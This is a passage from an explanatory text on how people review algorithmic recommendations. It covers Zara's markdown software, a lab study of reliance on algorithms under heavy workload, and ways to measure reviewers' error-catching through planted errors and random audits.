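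Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that the managers were still following their old rule of cutting the price of anything that wouldn't sell out before the sales ended. The median markdown was zero in the software's recommendations and 20% in the managers' decisions. Managers were about 1 percentage point more likely to depart from the recommendation for each additional week that the stock would last at the current rate of sales.

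Clearing the stock can bring in less revenue than leaving some of it unsold. If 70 of 100 coats would sell at €50 and all of them at €30, the higher price brings in €3,500 and the lower one €3,000. But managers could see unsold stock on their reports, whereas the extra revenue was only a forecast.

Zara changed the screen twice. In summer 2011 it began showing managers how much clearance revenue they had earned, as a share of the stock's full-price value. This had no clear effect. A year later it added the manager's own figure from the same week of the previous year, so managers could see whether they were doing better or worse. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by more than 9 percentage points compared with managers in the other countries.

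Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this wasn't a randomised experiment. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used the countries with Zara-owned stores as a comparison group, although managers there also saw the new screens and had helped to design them. After the second change, adherence to the software rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed it least beforehand and fell by 5 among those who had followed it most. Some of that is probably chance, because a manager with an unusually high or low figure in one season tends to be closer to average in the next.

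Clearance revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, but managers gained three years' experience with the software, which may explain some of the improvement. The pilot is better evidence that following the software's recommendations increased revenue. Without such evidence, a company shouldn't treat higher acceptance as an improvement, because a screen that makes managers more likely to follow good recommendations might also make them more likely to follow bad ones.

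### Workload

Zara's managers also differed in how they responded to a heavier workload. For each additional group of products that needed its own price, managers in countries with Zara-owned stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the software's recommendations. They often merged price groups, which left them with fewer decisions the following week. Franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely to depart from the recommendations, though this effect was less certain. They apparently let the software do the extra work.

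*Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which roughly 400 people recommended jokes to customers, who arrived slowly or quickly. Some participants had advice from a good algorithm, some had advice from a poor one and some had none. People followed the advice more often when the algorithm was good and when faster arrivals made their workload heavier. Those with the good algorithm made better recommendations than those with no algorithm, and those with the poor one did slightly worse.

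Participants with an algorithm served customers faster than those without one only when the algorithm was good and the load was heavy, although all participants would have benefited from working faster. In the other conditions, those with an algorithm spent time deciding whether to take its advice. A company that buys software to speed up its staff may therefore be disappointed if it also expects them to think about every recommendation. Keppler says in the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* that managers need to decide whether an algorithm is mainly there to help people work faster or more accurately.

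Under a heavy load, participants with the good algorithm relied on it more and more as the experiment went on. This worked well because its advice stayed good. If the algorithm had suddenly failed, the same habit would have led them to rubber-stamp bad advice, and a manager could not have predicted this from their earlier results.

### Planted errors

One way to get that warning is to plant errors and see whether reviewers find them. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. A shop could swap the forecasts for two products, or change an order from 40 punnets to 90, and have the system restore the correct figures before the order goes out.

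Planted errors give a direct estimate of *d*, the share of errors a reviewer corrects. If the company plants two errors each working day, a reviewer who normally sees one real error a week will see about 11 a week. The extra errors give the reviewer more practice and a reason to keep looking. After four weeks, the company will have results for 40 planted errors. If the reviewer found 28 of them, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%.

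That figure applies only to errors like the planted ones. Reviewers can easily spot swapped forecasts, but a forecast that is wrong because a competitor has closed looks normal. The test may also make reviewers suspicious of everything, so the company should count how many good outputs they change during it. Bainbridge objected that artificial failures destroy operators' trust in a system, which is a reason to tell reviewers about the test in advance and to reveal each planted error once they have dealt with it.

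In child welfare or the courts, an error planted to test reviewers could hurt someone if the system failed to remove it in time. Made-up cases are safer, although reviewers may recognise them. Allegheny County's faulty scores were an accidental test of how reviewers handle errors in real cases.

### Audits of approved outputs

In an audit, a second person looks instead for real errors in a random sample of outputs that reviewers approved. The auditor works out the right answer from the original records, ideally without seeing what the software or the reviewer decided. If reviewers approve 10,000 insurance payments in a month and an auditor finds that six of a sample of 200 are wrong, that suggests about 300 wrong payments that month, though the true number could plausibly be from about 110 to 640.

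The sample has to be random. Cigna's doctors would have looked careful if the company had counted only the denials that patients appealed. But random samples often miss rare errors. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no errors. A company can examine a larger share of the most expensive payments, as long as it allows for this when it estimates the total.

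Auditing a demand forecast is harder because the original records don't contain a right answer. The auditor can check whether the employee had evidence that the forecast was wrong, such as a customer's email about a cancelled order. Finding out whether review makes money still requires a randomised comparison, like those at the car-parts retailers and Zalando.

An audit should include outputs that reviewers changed as well as those they approved, because checking only approved outputs would find no errors by a reviewer who changes everything.
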